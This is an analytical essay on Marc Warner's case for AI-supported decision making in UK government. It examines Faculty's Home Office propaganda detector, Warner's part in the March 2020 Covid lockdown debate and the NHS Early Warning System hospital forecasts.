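# Marc Warner on AI in government and public-sector decisions

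## Who Marc Warner is and what he argues about AI in government

Marc Warner is a British physicist and technology executive. He co-founded the artificial intelligence company Faculty in 2014 and became chief technology officer of the consulting firm Accenture when it bought Faculty in March 2026. He argues that data science and AI can make government and the National Health Service (NHS) better and cheaper, as long as people keep control of the important decisions. He has a commercial interest in this claim because Faculty sells these services to the government. He also has more practical experience in this area than most advocates. Faculty built a detector for terrorist videos with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and a forecasting tool for NHS hospitals, and Warner took part in the Downing Street arguments before the first Covid-19 lockdown.

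Warner grew up in Bedford, studied physics at Imperial College London, took a doctorate in quantum computing and researched quantum sensing on a fellowship at Harvard, according to his official Accenture biography, *Marc Warner*. In *Without Marc Warner “thousands would be dead”*, a 2021 New Statesman interview, Williams traces his interest in AI to the early 2010s and to worries about its safety that he encountered in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work. Warner had assumed the mathematics would be too hard until he opened a textbook and found it much like that of physics. With Angie Ma and Andrew Brookes, he set up a fellowship that placed recent science PhDs in companies as data scientists. The business traded as ASI Data Science until 2019, when it became Faculty. According to the publicity for Metacast's 2025 podcast *Marc Warner on AI, State Capacity, and Britain's Technological Future*,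 he left physics because he believed AI would be the century's most important science. He gave Williams a humbler reason for staying, "loyalty to friends". In 2019, under Theresa May, he joined the AI Council, a panel of outside experts that advised the government. More than 400 Faculty staff moved with him to Accenture, UKTN reported in *Faculty founder named Accenture CTO after acquisition*.

Much of Warner's argument depends on the terms "decision support" and "human oversight". Decision support is software that gives a person forecasts or analysis to use in making a decision. Human oversight means that a person can understand, question and overrule a system's output, and answers for the result. For example, a council officer might have to decide on a January afternoon where to send the gritting lorries. A program that forecasts each road's overnight temperature and marks the roads likely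 to freeze is decision support. The officer has oversight if she can see why the program forecasts ice on the bypass, question the forecast (perhaps because the sensor there has been faulty since Christmas) and send the lorries elsewhere, and if she has to explain her decision when a car slides off an untreated road. If she gets only a ranked list with no reasons, and has ten minutes to act on it, she has the software without the oversight, even though she formally makes the decision.

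### The argument

Warner starts from the condition of the state. "The NHS has to be better and cheaper," he told Williams, pointing to government spending over the previous 18 months of the pandemic. He gave a broader reason in *Human Led Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 lecture at Gresham College in London, where he said that Britain was in a prosperity crisis and that its GDP had "essentially flatlined" since 2008. That is somewhat overstated, because total output did grow, though slowly, while output per head nearly stood still. Either way, such a country has trouble paying for services whose costs keep rising.

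From there he moves to companies like his own, saying in 2021 that technology firms are "one of the important ways" to improve government. He did not compare this option with governments hiring data scientists themselves. Instead, he defended Faculty's motives, saying that private work often pays better and brings less scrutiny, so the firm takes on public work out of a sense of mission. That may well be true, but it does not help a minister decide whether to hire a firm or recruit staff.

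Warner explains AI in deliberately plain terms. It "isn't scary robot stuff", he said in the Evening Standard's *Data driven* (2022). It looks for patterns in a large set of data and uses them to predict what is likely to happen. In the Gresham lecture he used the example of cats and dogs plotted on a graph by weight and tooth length. The computer guesses at a line between them, counts how many animals are on the wrong side, then shifts the line and counts again until it separates the two groups. A new animal then gets the label of the side it falls on. Neural networks do the same with far more measurements and far more convoluted boundaries. This method suits questions that recur often and have a long record of past answers, and much of public administration consists of such questions.

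Warner therefore prefers narrow AI, meaning systems that solve one specific problem. In *The Notebook*, a City AM column, he wrote in early 2024 that "we can safely embrace narrow AI as fast as possible", but that general AI, a universal problem solver like a human being, calls for extreme caution. In the Gresham lecture, he makes the same division using a green zone, for systems people have understood and controlled for decades, and a red zone, where people can no longer understand or control them. The division is sensible for the danger he has in mind, which is losing control of a powerful machine, but it helps much less with ordinary error. A narrow program that picks out benefit claimants for investigation can treat thousands of people unfairly while staying in the green zone, so he claims too much when he calls such AI "completely safe".

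Warner thinks organisations need more than good technology to benefit from AI. He told Williams that many had experimented with it and got little from it because several things have to go right together. An organisation must apply AI to the right problem, build good models, scale them effectively, embed them in the way it works and connect things across its departments. "Unless you get all of that right, you won't actually see the value," he said. Even if each of these five conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met (an illustrative figure, not Warner's), only about one project in three would meet them all. In the 2024 column, he advised starting from the outcome you want and breaking the change into steps that are each worth having on their own.

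Finally, Warner argues that AI should "support you, not supplant you", as the column puts it. The Gresham lecture explains why with a story about a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot smashes the door on its way out. When told to spare the door, it treads on the cat, and when told to spare both, it snatches a coffee from another customer. Each new instruction prevents the last failure but allows another, because nobody can write down all the common sense behind a simple request. Faculty's response is what it calls human-led AI, which is designed around human decision makers who stay in control. Warner gave it three tenets: a governance mechanism controls what each algorithm does, engineers can test each component separately, and the system can explain itself.

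All of these are properties of software. Whether an official has the time, knowledge and standing to overrule the software depends on the office she works in, which the tenets do not cover. *Home Office*, a chapter of Faculty's book about its own projects, gives a rule for where the person belongs. Faculty recommends automating actions that are numerous and individually matter little. Where each action matters more, it recommends building AI into the tools people use at the point of decision, so that they can test scenarios or receive a recommended course. Applying this rule is difficult because it requires deciding which actions matter little, and to whom.

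### What has changed since 2021

The largest change in Warner's argument is in its scope. In early 2024 he was telling readers of City AM to pick specific problems. That May, Faculty and the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, published a joint report, *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), by Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues. In the foreword, Warner and Blair wrote that AI could help reimagine the state "almost everywhere" and could save up to £40 billion a year with the technology of the day. That figure is the institute's estimate of what wide adoption could save, net of costs. The foreword offers a way to reconcile the two positions, since it describes much of government as repeatable tasks on a mass scale, and many narrow problems might add up to nearly everything. But the report emphasises generative AI because it is general-purpose, and envisages a digital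 assistant for every citizen and a "National Policy Twin" to help ministers make strategic decisions. Companies also became more central to the argument. They had been described as one important way to improve government, but now "none of this" would be possible without them, partly because of the computing power required.

By autumn 2025 Warner was writing about general AI systems as a near prospect. In *Like Covid, we ignore AI exponentials at our peril*, he cited a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the length of task AI can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019. Faculty had applied the trend to banking and projected that AI could take over 15-minute tasks by 2026, half-day tasks by 2029, and jobs lasting several days by the early 2030s. He added that the forecast works best for well-defined tasks with plenty of data, a caveat that matters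 more for a social services department than for a bank.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Close to zero'*, reported that Warner told an Accenture-sponsored Fortune event in October 2026 that the number of large enterprise or government processes truly reinvented around AI was "basically close to zero". Warner said most organisations had used AI for peripheral tasks like meeting notes and marketing, much as early factories used electricity only for lighting before they redesigned production around the motor. He now called AI transformations "politics projects" and said that until recently he had thought of them as technology projects. His 2021 list already included embedding AI in the organisation, so he knew of this obstacle, but he now seems to attribute more of the difficulty to it.

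Other parts of his argument have held steady. In 2024 he still wanted services "better, faster and cheaper" and systems that are safe and explainable, and in the foreword he was willing to let government block systems that are not. His argument is least settled on who answers for a failure. Asked about AI agents that go wrong, he told the Fortune audience that the business owner generally answers for value, the technologist for function and the security chief for security. He added that, except for critical incidents, most organisations shouldn't worry much about "the blame game" yet. That is reasonable advice for a company trying things out, but a public body has less room to follow it, because a person wrongly refused a benefit cannot go to another provider and needs somebody to answer for the mistake now.

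### The Home Office propaganda tool

An early project is a fair test of Warner's conditions. In February 2018 the Home Office announced software, built with ASI Data Science for £600,000 of public money, that detects Islamic State propaganda videos. The problem was narrow and urgent. According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, the group's supporters had used more than 400 online platforms in 2017, and most links to a new item spread within two hours of its release. The developers trained a model on over 1,000 videos. It analyses pictures and sound, transcribes speech and classifies what the speakers are saying. It uses no data about the uploader.

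The Home Office said that the tool detected 94% of the propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy". The second figure means that the tool wrongly flags five of every 100,000 harmless videos, a false positive rate of 0.005%. According to Faculty, engineers at YouTube had named that rate as the highest they could work with, and the team tested for it on hundreds of thousands of randomly chosen videos. "Accuracy" is a poor word for this, because if 100 videos in a million are propaganda, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

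The department also said that only 50 videos in a million would need human review. This was wrong, as the department and ASI admitted to Channel 4 for its fact-check *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*. Fifty is the number of false alarms, and reviewers would have to watch every flagged video to find them. If 100 of the million videos were propaganda, Channel 4 estimated that reviewers would have 150 to watch. With the tool's 94% detection rate, the total would be 144, with six propaganda videos missed, and about a third of the flags would be mistakes. If only ten of the million were propaganda, the tool would catch about nine and still raise 50 false alarms, so more than four in five flags would be mistakes.

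In a later account, Faculty makes the same mistake on a larger scale. It says that at YouTube's five million uploads a day, the tool would wrongly flag 250 videos, few enough for one moderator to check. But the moderator would also have to check the genuine propaganda, which at Channel 4's illustrative rate brings the total to 720 videos. At two minutes each, that is 24 hours of viewing for each day's uploads. A large platform could easily hire enough moderators to do this, but one person could not do it alone.

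A random sample also reveals little about the videos most likely to confuse the software. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, had already lost videos when YouTube's AI mistook his research for extremism. Channel 4 asked whether footage of the Syrian war set off the new tool more often than other material, and John Gibson of ASI replied, "I don't know with confidence". Faculty has since written that the tool could tell propaganda from news and prayer videos, but gave no error rate for news or prayer videos. The Home Office wanted platforms to run the software during upload and stop most propaganda before it appeared. The software would act and a person may check afterwards, which makes it automation rather than decision support. Faculty's rule allows automation if each removal matters little, but a removal matters a great deal to an investigator who loses evidence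 of a war crime.

Critics also doubted that the tool would catch a determined opponent, and Wired reported in the month of the launch that Islamic State could easily dodge it. Tom Drew, the Home Office official who commissioned the work, argues reasonably in Faculty's chapter that propagandists can escape the model only by changing their message, because the model analyses what speakers say. But Gibson told Channel 4 that the team had concentrated on the group's official and quasi-official films, so the 94% figure applied to that kind of video at that time. By July 2020 the propaganda was moving elsewhere. Faculty's *Memes and Daesh propaganda* (2020) describes a shift towards disposable material made by supporters and attributes it to the group's loss of territory. Faculty thought it could build models for that material too, with more human scrutiny.

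In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that no company had adopted the tool, although the Home Office was offering it free. Warner had seen this risk at the launch, where he said that companies would need to get on board for the software to be effective, IBTimes UK reported. His conditions broadly account for the outcome. The problem was real, the model was good on the videos it was built for, and it ran about as fast as a video plays. The tool failed at embedding. The Home Office had paid for the software, but the upload systems belonged to other organisations, and the department could not redesign their work. The big platforms already had their own detectors. Small ones would have had to install the tool, staff the reviews and deal with angry users, for a benefit that went mostly to the public.

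Warner's list is so broad that it can account for almost any failure after the event, which weakens his explanation. The list also omits whether the organisation wants the system. His later phrase, "politics projects", comes closer to what went wrong in 2018.

Faculty still describes the tool as a success, arguing that it proved detection was possible and so pushed the large platforms to do more. Drew says foreign partners told the Home Office that it "really shifted the needle". That may be true, but the evidence is the recollection of the people who commissioned the work, one of whom later joined Faculty. The Home Office itself had acknowledged at the launch that many of the major companies had their own technology. It offered the tool in 2018 to help smaller sites, such as Vimeo, Telegra.ph and pCloud, and a year later none of them was using it.

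## March 2020: what Warner saw of government decisions and what he would change

Two years after the propaganda detector launched, Warner got a much closer view of how government uses information. Faculty had won an open competition to help NHSX, the joint digital unit of the NHS and the health department, build its AI skills, and signed the contract on 13 February 2020. On 3 March he offered NHSX help with Covid-19, and from 9 March he worked on it almost full time. He described what he saw to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in *Witness statement of Marc Warner, CEO of Faculty Science Ltd* (Warner, 2023). He was writing more than three years later, without his NHS email or his WhatsApp messages, which he had deleted under clients' information rules, and he warned that he could not guarantee every detail. His brother Ben, then an adviser in Downing Street, kept notebooks. *First Witness Statement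 of Ben Warner* (Ben Warner, 2023) supports much of Marc's account and fills in some of what it leaves out.

### Briefings on paper

In early March, senior decision makers got their main figures on printed PowerPoint slides, which sometimes contradicted the figures people were quoting aloud. The slides also left out some projections of the disease's progress, so people worked them out by hand in the meeting. Warner recalls a briefing that gave the virus's doubling time as 6–7 days when the data showed 2–3. Over two weeks, infections would multiply about 4 to 5 times at the rate in the briefing, but about 25 to 128 times at the rate in the data.

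| Doubling time | 1,000 infections after two weeks | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4,000 | 47 days |
| 6 days | about 5,000 | 40 days |
| 3 days | about 25,000 | 20 days |
| 2 days | 128,000 | 13 days |

Even at the slowest growth rate Warner thought the data supported, there would be at least five times as many infections after two weeks as the briefing implied. The last column helps explain another error he remembers. In mid-March, some of the Prime Minister's briefings still showed the epidemic peaking in midsummer, while the NHS's graphs showed it peaking, he thinks, in April.

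Reliance on paper was only part of the problem. On 13 March the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the government in a crisis, recorded that its modelling data were arriving five to seven days late. If infections double every three days, they grow three- to fivefold during such a delay. SAGE concluded that there were more cases than it had thought, but that the epidemic was still on broadly the same trajectory. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said in July 2020 that the doubling time had been three days, not six or seven. The blog julesandjames (2023) sets out a complaint to the Inquiry that documents from March 2020 contradict Vallance's evidence about when SAGE realised this. A live screen would have given ministers fewer out-of-date numbers, but it would not have settled the experts' disagreement about what the numbers meant.

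Warner's own figures are not entirely consistent either. He writes that waiting another two doublings before lockdown, which he puts at one or perhaps two weeks, would have overwhelmed the NHS. But at 2–3 days each, two doublings take four to six days. They would take a week or more only if the spread had slowed by then, perhaps because of the restrictions that began on 16 March.

### The slide about hospital beds

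On Saturday 7 March Warner asked Vallance what he would find useful from the NHS data. He included notes from that conversation in slides he wrote over the weekend, at first to brief Faculty's own team. The government's strategy was to contain the virus, then delay and flatten its peak. Warner took this to imply herd immunity, meaning that the epidemic would end once enough people had caught the disease. He cited modelling that predicted 100,000 or more deaths. He compared the predicted number of hospital patients, at least 200,000, with the NHS's roughly 100,000 beds and wrote that the NHS would be "completely overwhelmed" at the peak.

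This was a crude forecast. His statement leaves unclear whether the 200,000 were all the patients over the whole epidemic. If they were, they would not all need a bed on the same day. Spread evenly over 12 weeks and staying eight days each (illustrative figures), they would fill about 19,000 beds at a time. The peak could have been much higher, because patients do not arrive evenly in an epidemic and his figure was a minimum. People with other illnesses were also already in many of the beds. Better estimates soon supported his alarm. Ben Warner noted at a meeting on 8 March that the peak would need 90,000 beds, apparently for intensive care, when there were 7,000. A paper the brothers helped write on 14 March, using work by the Imperial College epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, put the shortage at 200,000 beds even with the best measures then under consideration.

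The government already had the warning. According to a paper circulated to SAGE on 3 March, demand for beds would probably overtake supply "well before the peak" in the reasonable worst case. Warner asked whether the plan still made sense. In his slides, he questioned the belief that suppressing the first wave would only cause a worse one later, and the assumption that a vaccine was years away. If a vaccine came sooner, the country could hold infections down and wait for it. He was right to question the vaccine timeline, since Britain began vaccinating in December 2020.

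Warner thinks nobody felt able to challenge the strategy because the expertise needed was so broad. The Inquiry's second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), found a related problem. John Edmunds, a member of SPI-M, the pandemic modelling group that reported to SAGE, told the Inquiry that the modellers were slow to study lockdown because they were unsure it was politically acceptable. Ministers could hardly choose a policy that nobody had modelled for them. Between 8 and 10 March the Warners decided that Ben should phone Ferguson to ask, as Marc recalls, for scenarios the NHS could cope with. Ben knows of no modelling of such strict measures before the work Ferguson sent to Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, on 15 March.

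### The meeting on 14 March

Warner attended two small meetings with Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister. At one, probably in the week of 9 March, the Cabinet Secretary explained how pushing the peak into summer would lower it. Warner was there as "the data expert" and said nothing, but afterwards he told Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, that Johnson did not know enough about the choices ahead of him. Over dinner on 12 March, Warner told Cummings and Ben that he was very concerned about the plan. After another dinner the next evening, they decided to take the case to Johnson directly.

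On Saturday 14 March, Cummings wheeled a whiteboard into Johnson's office. One curve showed an epidemic with no restrictions, in which more than 100,000 people would die in hospital corridors. A second showed that the current plan would flatten the peak but still overwhelm the NHS, and would force a late lockdown anyway. A third drawing, headed "Actual Plan", showed an early lockdown and more hospital capacity keeping cases within what hospitals could handle. Ben Warner explained the data and Cummings the consequences. Marc had come in case Johnson had questions about the data, but Johnson had none. Marc says he said almost nothing, and his brother Ben does not think he spoke at all.

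According to both statements, Johnson accepted that the strategy had to change, though Marc thought he still wanted to consult Vallance and Whitty. The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and the lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cites modelling in which this led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. Better briefings might well have brought the 14 March conversation forward, but they seem less likely to have shortened the nine days after it, because the Prime Minister had by then seen the essential figures.

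### A contractor in the room

Cummings made a much larger claim for Warner. In May 2021 he told a joint hearing of the Commons Science and Technology and Health and Social Care committees that without Warner "thousands of people would be dead", and that if he had been prime minister he would have given Warner something close to "kingly authority" over the response. Warner rolled his eyes when Williams reminded him of this, and said Faculty just tried to do its best. A person who had worked with him told Williams that Cummings deals in superlatives, with "very few shades of grey".

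The claim is more plausible than it sounds. If a week's delay caused about 23,000 deaths, an average day's delay caused more than 3,000, so the claim would hold if Warner brought lockdown forward by just one day. Nobody can show that he did, and other people were reaching the same view. When Ben Warner asked SAGE on 13 March whether the proposed measures were enough, Edmunds, Ferguson and Jeremy Farrar, head of the Wellcome Trust, argued forcefully that they were not. Two days later Angela McLean, chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, sent SAGE a graph almost identical to one Ben had drawn. The Warners and Cummings reached this view early and had unusual access to Johnson, which probably made some difference to the timing of lockdown.

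Critics object to that access because Warner ran a company with an NHS contract and was in the room while the Prime Minister was changing national policy. He replies that he attended "a tiny fraction" of the meetings on the response, four or five. His own list is a little longer: possibly one Cabinet meeting, one SAGE meeting, a few daily meetings in Downing Street and the two with Johnson. He says officials wanted him there because Faculty had seen how different parts of the health service counted things. At SAGE on 18 March, by his account, he gave no substantive advice and was finding out what decision makers needed from the data systems.

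Warner's silence in Johnson's office is weak evidence about his influence, because he had written the slides, argued against the plan for a week and, according to Ben, helped write the briefing paper that morning. He also says the "Actual Plan" grew out of alternatives he had been exploring. His position at SAGE was awkward too. An addendum to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), the record of the 13 March meeting, divides those attending into scientific experts, government attendees who listen and supply context, and the secretariat. Warner, a supplier collecting requirements for a system his company was building, does not fit neatly into any of these groups, and a rival supplier would have valued the same access.

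Marc's brother, Ben Warner, had worked at Faculty until September 2019 and joined Downing Street that December at Cummings's suggestion. Marc says the relationship was not a conflict of interest under civil service policy. He disclosed it informally as soon as he started, and formally on 1 April 2020, after both meetings with Johnson and the SAGE meeting. The Guardian later criticised Ben and Cummings for attending SAGE. Ben was an observer there and, by his estimate, spoke perhaps ten times in 18 months, though his question on 13 March did influence the discussion.

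Neither statement suggests that Warner argued for lockdown to win business, and a lockdown had no obvious benefit for a data company. In an emergency, officials were right to hear from someone who understood the hospital figures, but they should have kept a better record of those conversations. Warner received no agenda, minutes or emails for the meetings with Johnson and took no notes, so the public has to rely mainly on the memories of people who were on the same side of the argument.

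### Where the AI was

Williams judged that Faculty's most important contribution to the pandemic response was arguably Warner's challenge to the herd immunity plan, which came from his own analysis and not from any model the company had built. This complicates the argument for using AI in government. The most important analysis that March weekend compared two numbers, and Ben Warner says simple calculations were enough to tell the strategies apart. No British government had a record of past lockdown decisions from which an AI could learn. Marc Warner did help recruit data scientists from Goldman Sachs to build an economic model alongside an Oxford simulator of the epidemic, so that ministers could weigh jobs against infections, but he does not believe it was widely used.

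The episode supports his belief that people must be able to question a system's output. It also suggests that a government with better software but the same habits could still end up with a bad plan.

Faculty's technical work in those weeks was more basic than AI, and it dealt with the paper problem. The NHS built its Covid-19 Data Store with Faculty, Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon and Google to bring together datasets from across the health service. Staff from these companies collected, cleaned and checked the data, and presented them for use. Much of the difficulty was in definitions. If a patient enters intensive care at 11pm, after the evening count, one hospital may record the admission that day and another the next. Either is sensible, but a minister comparing the totals needs to know which rule each hospital follows.

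The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, tried out a digital dashboard a few weeks into the pandemic, but staff still typed in its figures. Warner credits the Data Store and two dashboards, one for senior decision makers and one for the public, with moving the country to more automatic and consistent reporting. The decision makers' dashboard defined each field, so officials could look up answers they had previously needed from him. The secretariat and SPI-M got automatic feeds, and by mid-April Downing Street no longer needed him there. His account is good evidence that the system was useful, though he helped build it. The dashboards arrived too late to inform the decision to lock down. They also could not have counted infections that nobody had tested for, and the Inquiry blames limited testing and poor surveillance for much of the early ignorance.

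### What Warner would change

Warner told the Inquiry that the response fell short of what citizens deserved, mainly because of "problems with the system". He says the early phase suffered from thin plans, an inability to challenge them, slow information and a crude balance between health and the economy. His remedies extend beyond technology to better pay for civil servants, perhaps indexed to the private sector, and rules that make it easier to remove poor performers. He also thinks government rewards short-term caution and lets too many people veto a good idea.

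The Inquiry agrees with much of Warner's diagnosis. Hallett recommends a register of experts, refreshed through open calls, and argues that dissent helps guard against groupthink. She also wants governments to tell their scientists their aims, which might have led the scientists to model lockdown sooner. These measures address the failure of March 2020 more directly than Warner's proposals on pay. Edmunds and Ferguson were university scientists, and many of SAGE's advisers worked unpaid, so higher civil service salaries would not have changed what they thought ministers would accept.

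The two accounts differ more on individuals. Warner says most of the blame in March and April does not lie with the people in post. The Inquiry describes a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government and, according to *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025), mostly blames Cummings and Johnson for it. Warner names culture as one reason people could not challenge the plan, but says nothing about Cummings's part in that culture. He knew Cummings personally before the pandemic and may view him generously. Not every early mistake was a failure of the system. According to Pym, the Inquiry found that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment, and it called this the wrong approach.

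Marc Warner's argument about pay and hiring is stronger when applied to the government's own technical staff. Ben Warner says that Downing Street had no specialist in science, analytics, data or technology when he arrived in December 2019. He became a special adviser, a post normally meant for political advice, largely because government could fill it quickly. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee described similar weaknesses in its March 2025 report on the use of AI in government. It reported that about half the posts advertised in civil service digital and data recruitment campaigns in 2024 had gone unfilled, and that an estimated 28% of central government systems were outdated. The committee warned that poor data and old systems were putting AI adoption at risk. These findings support Marc Warner's complaints, but they are as much a reason to build up public teams as to hire companies.

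Warner leans towards relying on companies because, he argues, the most advanced technology is in the private sector. He says government therefore needs "trusted relationships with very capable suppliers", and that its procurement rules often produce poor suppliers, waste and delay. In a 2025 podcast for Metacast he added that the rules favour foreign technology companies. The Public Accounts Committee worried about a few large suppliers dominating the market. Trusted relationships can also shut out newcomers, and slow procurement rules exist partly so that outsiders can see why one company got the work. The changes Warner wanted would probably have helped Faculty, then a British company and now part of Accenture, a multinational based in Dublin.

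He also regrets that government closes down things that work. His examples are the Vaccine Taskforce, the monitoring of waste water for the virus, and Faculty's hospital forecasting tool, which he wanted the NHS to turn into a permanent system for tracking infectious disease. His company built that tool, so his request has to rest on how well the forecasts worked.

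## The NHS Early Warning System: how people were meant to stay in control

The dashboards Faculty helped build in spring 2020 showed how many Covid-19 patients were in hospital. A manager deciding whether to cancel hip operations or lend out a ventilator also needed to know how many there would be in two or three weeks. Faculty built the Early Warning System (EWS) with the NHS to forecast that number, and NHS teams began getting access in July 2020.

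The system drew on the Covid-19 Data Store. National Health Executive's *NHS harnessing predictive tech to help coronavirus forecasting* (2020) lists bed use and calls to NHS 111, the health service's telephone advice line, among its inputs. Faculty's *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic* adds positive tests and data on people's movements from Apple and Google. Calls give earlier warning than bed use because people often ring for advice before they are ill enough to need a hospital bed.

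Every day the EWS forecast how many Covid-19 patients each NHS trust would admit over the next three weeks, and which types of bed they would need. A trust typically runs one to three hospitals. In *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), a case study for the technology trade body techUK, Faculty reported that the system covered 137 trusts, made 500 forecasts a day and had about 1,000 users. Warner told the Covid-19 Inquiry that the NHS's incident directors consulted it daily when deciding where to move patients and send ventilators. Trusts used it to judge how much routine surgery they could restart. In January 2021, London ran out of intensive care beds. According to Faculty's *AI is technology for human decision makers*, a chapter of the company's book, the forecasts then helped NHS leaders choose where helicopters should take critically ill patients, to avoid hospitals that the wave would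 reach next.

### Borrowing from similar hospitals

Faculty writes that NHS analysts had already tried to forecast hospital by hospital and concluded that it was impossible, partly because the data were so patchy. A hospital's own figures describe it best, but they are unreliable when they cover only a few days. The average of similar hospitals is steadier but leaves out local differences. A Bayesian hierarchical model combines the two and gives the hospital's own figures more weight as they accumulate.

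A simple version shows the principle. It is an illustration and does not reproduce the EWS's own equations:

estimate = w × (the hospital's own average) + (1 − w) × (the average of similar hospitals)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of days of data, σ² measures how much the hospital's admissions vary from day to day, and τ² measures how much the true averages of similar hospitals differ. Suppose a hospital has averaged 20 admissions a day, similar hospitals average 12, τ² is 25 and σ² is 100. After four days σ²/n is 25, so w is 25/50, or 0.5, and the estimate is 16, halfway between the two averages. After sixteen days σ²/n is 6.25, so w rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 18.4.

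| Days of data | Weight on own average (w) | Estimated admissions a day | 95% range for the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 2 to 22 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 16 | 9 to 23 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 18.4 | 14 to 23 |

The ranges, which assume bell-shaped variation, matter as much as the estimates. A hospital with no data still gets a forecast, but a manager can see from the range that it is little better than a guess. Borrowing can also make an estimate worse. If the virus is spreading on this hospital's own wards and its true average really is 20, the early estimate of 16 is too low just when the manager most needs a warning.

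Forecasting was harder for the EWS than this, because the average itself keeps changing in an epidemic. The system therefore combined trends from different trusts. If admissions rose at several neighbouring trusts but not at another, it used that information in the forecasts for all of them.

### What the users saw

One way Faculty tried to keep people in control was to start with the decision a user had to make and leave out any analysis that did not help with it. Myles Kirby, who ran Faculty's healthcare business, said that most analytical software overwhelms people with charts. That is probably true for a director with ten minutes before a meeting, but one who doubts a forecast may want the figures that the designers removed.

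The EWS also came with explanations that showed users how much a trust's forecast depended on its recent admissions and how much on local test results. If a mass testing campaign had just begun locally, a manager would have good reason to discount a forecast based mainly on the rise in positive tests.

Users could also see earlier forecasts overlaid with the real figures. The aim was calibrated trust, which means relying on a model as much as its past accuracy warrants. Warner told the Inquiry that people should trust it "neither too much nor too little". This comparison is the most valuable of the features because anyone can use it to see that last month's forecasts were too high, even though few people can judge a statistical model by its equations.

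Past accuracy can mislead too. If a forecast of full beds prompts a hospital to move patients elsewhere, the beds never fill and a useful warning looks like a mistake. Accuracy in steady weeks is also weak evidence of accuracy when an epidemic turns. In *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (2024), Manley, Bayley and colleagues checked England's official projections from November 2021 to December 2022. They found that the projections were generally least accurate around turning points and ran too high far more often than too low. A manager who had learned to rely on such projections during a steady rise would have trusted them too much at the peak.

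Finally, the NHS's emergency team discussed the output every day with the data scientists. Ming Tang, NHS England's chief data and analytics officer, valued having the model, "the gut feel and the experience in the room together". These meetings may have done more for human oversight than anything on the dashboard, because they gave officials a regular time to object and someone who could answer. But they took a lot of staff, and Faculty eventually put about 20 people on the project, nearly a fifth of its workforce. A manager who opened the dashboard alone in a small trust had no data scientists to discuss the charts with.

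### A predicted rise in the Midlands

Faculty's best example of an explanation changing a decision comes from an unnamed Midlands city. The EWS and other models predicted a spike there, and people in government thought the city would need a local lockdown. John Mansir, then a senior data scientist at Faculty, recalls that the team looked into why the model predicted the rise. The extra cases were all in one hospital, and there were no broader signs of community spread. The team suggested that the NHS first investigate transmission inside the hospital, which turned out to be the cause. The right response was better infection control on the wards. A lockdown would have seriously harmed the city while doing little about the source.

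Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022) explain in *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* that the published admissions figures included people who tested positive after they were already in hospital. It was therefore easy to mistake an outbreak on a ward for a wave of new patients.

The explanation stopped officials from drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct forecast. The case supports Warner's view that people need to know why a model makes a prediction, but it does not show that they could recognise a bad one. Faculty's claim that the region was "saved from a costly lockdown" is also too strong, because officials might have found the cause themselves before imposing one.

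Faculty's data scientists also investigated the figures. Keith Willett, who directed the NHS's Covid-19 response, praised the team running the EWS for picking out trusts of interest and explaining changes in their figures. That was good service, but officials who need the supplier's help to question a system have less control over it than they seem to, and they may lose some of that control when the contract ends.

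### How good were the forecasts?

Most of the evidence comes from Faculty and its clients, and they differ on how important the tool was. In his statement, Warner called the EWS "one of many key pieces" of information behind the NHS's decisions. Faculty later called it "the analytical centrepiece" of the process. Warner's version is more believable because he gave it in formal evidence and it fits Tang's description of meetings where people weighed the model against experience. But his view of the tool in use was limited, because he returned to Faculty full time in mid-July 2020, the month of the rollout, and did less for the NHS that winter.

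Warner also said that the tool had supplied "millions of accurate individual predictions". Their accuracy is harder to check than their number, which Faculty elsewhere puts at over half a million. The two figures may differ because the predictions were counted differently. At 500 a day, the EWS would have made about 330,000 forecasts between its launch and May 2022, or nearly seven million if each of the 21 days in a forecast is counted separately.

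The clients' praise is evidence that the tool was useful. Willett said it let the national team review likely problems one to two weeks ahead and start planning for them, although that is shorter than the three weeks Faculty advertises. Simon Stevens, then chief executive of NHS England, called it a contribution nobody else had made to that problem. The clients were senior people who had used the forecasts under great pressure, but they had also chosen the supplier, and Warner acknowledges that Faculty collected Willett's and Tang's comments for its own case study. Faculty (2022) announced that the tool had won a Health Service Journal partnership award in March 2022, but the award recognised the collaboration and came with no published test of the forecasts.

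Faculty's only public accuracy figure for the EWS is that it was 112% better at predicting admissions than "a simpler model". Faculty does not name the simpler model or explain the percentage. Error can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure may mean that the simpler model's error was 2.12 times the EWS's. In that case the EWS cut the error by about 53%, which would be impressive if the simpler model was a reasonable one.

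No detailed forecast errors, independent evaluation or official transparency record for the EWS appears to be public. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes the government's standard form for such records, but Faculty's central NHS work on the tool was ending by 2023, before the form became compulsory. This is frustrating because about 1,000 NHS staff could compare the forecasts with the outcomes on their own screens, and the NHS could have published the same comparison at little cost.

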